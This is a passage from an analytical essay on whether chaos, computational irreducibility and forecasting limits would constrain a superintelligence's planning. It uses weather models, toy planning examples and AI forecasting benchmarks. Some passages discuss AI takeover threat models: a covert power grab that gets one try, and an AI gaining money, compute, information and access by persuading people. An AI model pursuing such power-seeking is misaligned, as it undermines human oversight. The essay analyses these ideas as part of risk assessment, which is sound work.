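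This evidence is weak because, in the same data, chief executives' scores rise with company size, from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.85. The scores also reflect who gets each job and don't measure how much better a far more intelligent person would do it. Barak and Edelman say their claims are not mathematically proven. AI Impacts agrees with them that extra intelligence brings smaller gains in chaotic settings, but doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

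### The arguments from complexity and irreducibility

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AI cannot even equal human intelligence. They reason that human intelligence comes from the brain and nervous system, which form a complex dynamic system, and that no mathematical model can make such a system work inside a computer. Smith thinks overcoming this barrier would require a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus (University at Buffalo, *New book co-written by UB philosopher*, 2022).

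The brain is a complex dynamic system, but so is the atmosphere, and computer models predict it usefully for a week or more and reproduce many of its statistics for much longer. An AI could also acquire a human ability without copying the brain. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, and AI agents held five of the top ten places in a forecasting contest that August. This is evidence against the claim that a computer cannot deal with complex systems as well as a person can, though it does not show that AI can match every human ability.

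Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* describes computational irreducibility as the hard limit on what AI can do for science. An AI is itself a computation, so his principle of computational equivalence applies to it as it does to any other computer used for forecasting. But in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, Wolfram (2023) also says that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", features that someone can predict without running every step. He closely links scientific and technological progress to finding these pockets. A superintelligence might therefore gain a large advantage by finding pockets that people have missed.

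These arguments combine proofs, measurements and assumptions:

| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| Each extra step of a chaotic forecast requires a fixed amount of extra precision | Proved for simple maps; approximate in systems with one main growth rate |
| Some initial error always remains | Well established in physics |
| Day-to-day weather is unpredictable after about two weeks | Estimated with models |
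| Some simple systems have no general shortcut like rule 90's | Proved for rule 110 |
| Most complicated natural processes are irreducible | Conjectured |
| Chaos in the brain changes what people do | Chaos measured in neurons; its effect on behaviour mostly assumed |
| Economies and governments have a short forecast horizon | Assumed; nobody has measured how fast errors grow |
| A planner must predict exact states to reach its goals | Assumed, and often false |

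The last premise matters most. The reply *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that the same reasoning would rule out successful planning by people, who live in the same chaotic world. It argues that the real question is whether people have already found nearly all the predictable structure, and that there is no good reason to assume they have.

### Planning without long forecasts

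Suppose a contractor has to lay 20 concrete floors in a year, and each floor needs three dry days in a row. Each day has a 50% chance of being dry, independent of the others. Forecasts are perfect for the next ten days and useless after that. The crew needs a week's notice, so a booking made today is for days 8, 9 and 10.

If the contractor fixes all 20 dates the autumn before, each floor has a one-in-eight chance of three dry days, and on average 2.5 floors succeed. If the contractor checks the forecast every morning and books the crew whenever days 8 to 10 will be dry, every floor succeeds. The average wait for three dry days in a row is 14 days, so the 20 floors take about 280 days, plus a week for the first booking. A contractor with a perfect forecast for the whole year would not finish any sooner, because using each dry spell as it comes is already the best schedule.

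The advantage disappears if the crew needs too much notice:

| Notice | Chance that a floor succeeds |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 100% |
| 8 days | 50% |
| 9 days | 25% |
| 10 days or more | 12.5% |

Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, studied a more general version of this problem. A planner tries to keep some quantity, such as a firm's output, close to a moving target, and the cost of each adjustment grows with the square of its size. Long-range forecasts help because they allow gradual changes instead of sudden, expensive ones. But they found that short-range forecasts can be much more valuable, even when adjustment costs are large. In one case, adjusting is so expensive that the planner follows only about a tenth of the target's variation. The best plan then gives each further period at most 0.57 times the weight of the one before, so the target expected ten periods ahead counts for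 about 0.3% as much as the current one. The model assumes, however, that the planner can undo any mistake by paying to adjust again.

Small short-range advantages can also add up to a large long-range one, which weakens Barak and Edelman's argument. If one company's decisions make it grow 1% more than its rival every week, it will be 68% ahead after a year and about 13 times as large after five years. It would not need a five-year forecast to gain this lead, although rivals would try to copy whatever gave it the advantage.

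A planner can also avoid depending on details. AI Impacts accepts that an AI could beat people at pinball by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. Keeping reserves also makes the details matter less. Suppose a hospital uses an average of 100 bags of saline a day, with a standard deviation of 20, and gets a delivery every ten days. If the days are independent, it will use an average of 1,000 bags between deliveries, with a standard deviation of about 63. A stock of 1,150 will be enough 99% of the time, even though nobody can predict how many bags the hospital will use on a particular day.

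Sometimes a planner can force an outcome whatever anyone else does. In chess, a player with a king and a rook can checkmate a lone king within 16 moves without predicting where it will go, because the method includes an answer to every move. Nobody can calculate every reply in a full game, but a strong player can still win by reaching positions where most continuations are good. A spectator can therefore be almost certain that a chess program will beat an amateur without being able to predict its moves. Planning is harder outside chess, because planners cannot observe the whole situation and the rules can change.

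### Where these strategies fail

Replanning works only if the planner gets another chance. A plan with 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of working, has a 36% chance of success if any failure is final. If the planner can notice a failure and retry each step once, the chance rises to 95%. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), the American Economic Association's account of Millner and Heyen's work, gives the example of farmers, who cannot change their crops a couple of months after planting. A secret attempt to seize power might also get only one try, because a failed step could alert everyone else. In such cases, a superintelligence could find a plan with fewer or safer steps, but it could not remove the risk by correcting its mistakes later.

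The data-rate theorem implies that feedback also has to arrive faster than errors grow. If an error doubles every day and the planner can check only every ten days, the error grows about a thousandfold between checks. Some feedback is slow no matter how quickly the planner thinks. Measuring how many patients survive ten years after a treatment takes ten years. A superintelligence might find early signs that predict survival, but it would need long-term data to confirm them.

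Opponents can make themselves unpredictable on purpose. Someone who chooses rock, paper or scissors by rolling a die will, on average, win a third of the games, lose a third and draw a third against any opponent, however intelligent. How much randomness protects a player depends on the game. In chess, a lone king that moves at random still loses to a king and rook. Guards who patrol at random times can keep an intruder from timing a break-in, but they can't stop an intruder who is able to defeat every guard.

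### Predictors that are part of the world

A predictor inside the world it predicts faces another limit, which does not depend on chaos or computing speed. The physicist David Wolpert proved in 2008 that no such predictor can correctly answer every question about the world. For example, if it must answer yes or no to "Will your answer to this question be no?", either answer is wrong.

Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot both predict each other if someone can choose their questions independently. Suppose Ann must give the same answer as Bob, and Bob must give the opposite of Ann's. At most one can succeed. Two rival superintelligences therefore could not both predict each other perfectly.

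These theorems guarantee that a predictor will sometimes fail, but not that it will fail often. Most people can predict what they will have for breakfast, and the contractor does not need to know in January which days the crew will work in June. The problem is more serious when other people react to a forecast. A credible prediction that a bank will fail can make it fail by causing customers to withdraw their money. Traders who discover a pattern in prices may remove it by trading on it.

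Wolfram argues that an AI that makes full use of computation will be irreducible, so people cannot foresee everything it will do, even if they give it a carefully written "AI constitution". He says the only systematic way to prevent surprises is to give up some of that computing power. In 2023 he thought ChatGPT was mostly doing shallow computation, because data passes through its network only once for each piece of text. But he suspected that a system that keeps reading its own output could, in principle, carry out any computation.

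Wolfram is right that nobody can work out every consequence of a complicated program in advance, but irreducibility does not imply his further claim that nobody could prove that an AI will never do anything "crazy", on any realistic definition of the word. For example, a program could run rule 30 for a billion rows and then print "black" or "white" according to the colour of the central cell. There may be no quick way to predict which word it will print, but we can easily prove that it will print nothing else. Undecidability rules out a method that works for every program, but a designer can still choose a program whose important properties are provable.

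In practice, "does no harm" is much harder to define than "prints one of two words", and whether an action does harm depends on how the rest of the world responds. A superintelligence would face the same difficulty if it wanted a guarantee about a successor it was building.

### How far ahead people and AI can forecast human affairs

How much these limits matter in politics, business and war depends partly on how predictable large groups of people are. Nobody has measured how fast prediction errors grow in these areas, as researchers have for the atmosphere, so the best evidence comes from forecasters' records.

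The forecasting website Metaculus has compared AI systems with professional forecasters since 2024. Most questions are about events in the next few months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking, but only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

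In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result for superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. That comparison is less direct because the institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024. Another reason for caution, reported in *The copier line*, is that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price on questions where ForecastBench showed them one, and none demonstrably beat it.

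If people and AI have equal forecasting scores, both may have reached the limit of what anyone can predict, or AI may be passing the human level as it improves, as chess programs did in the 1990s. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that forecasting scores have no absolute scale, because they depend on how hard the questions are. A ranking can therefore show who is best, but not how close the best forecaster is to the limit. It is slightly better evidence of a limit that forecasters fail to beat market prices, since a price combines information from many people, but a forecaster with better models or private information might still beat the market.

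For longer periods, the best evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting experts' political and economic forecasts in the 1980s. In his first large study, their accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts three to five years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues later scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that extended up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. How far ahead forecasts are useful therefore depends on the question.

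Neither study shows that errors in human affairs grow exponentially or that a superintelligence would face the same horizon. The experts may have failed because they had poor models or too little information, or because nobody could have predicted the outcomes. AI systems have only recently become good forecasters, so there is no comparable record of how their accuracy falls over five or ten years.

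### What more intelligence could improve

Craig and Selz's estimates suggest that a perfect weather model would extend useful forecasts by only a day or two. A superintelligence could try to build that model, and it might gain a little more by estimating the initial conditions more accurately from existing observations. Beyond some point it would need better instruments, and even those could not extend forecasts past the intrinsic limit.

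Nobody can yet make a similar estimate for human affairs. A superintelligence could read far more published material than any team of analysts, combine it consistently and test many more models against it. These abilities could greatly improve forecasts if most human errors come from overlooking public information or reasoning badly about it. But public data may contain no trace of a decision a president has told nobody about. Predicting that decision might require private messages, conversations with the people involved or other access that intelligence alone does not provide.

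Carrying out a plan also requires resources. A superintelligence that knew exactly which air to warm to divert a storm would still need the energy to warm it. If it lacked resources at first, it could earn money, design better sensors or persuade people to give it access. But this would take time, and people could notice and refuse. An AI seeking power would probably gain more from money, computers and access to information than from trying to predict events ten years ahead, because those resources would be useful in many futures.
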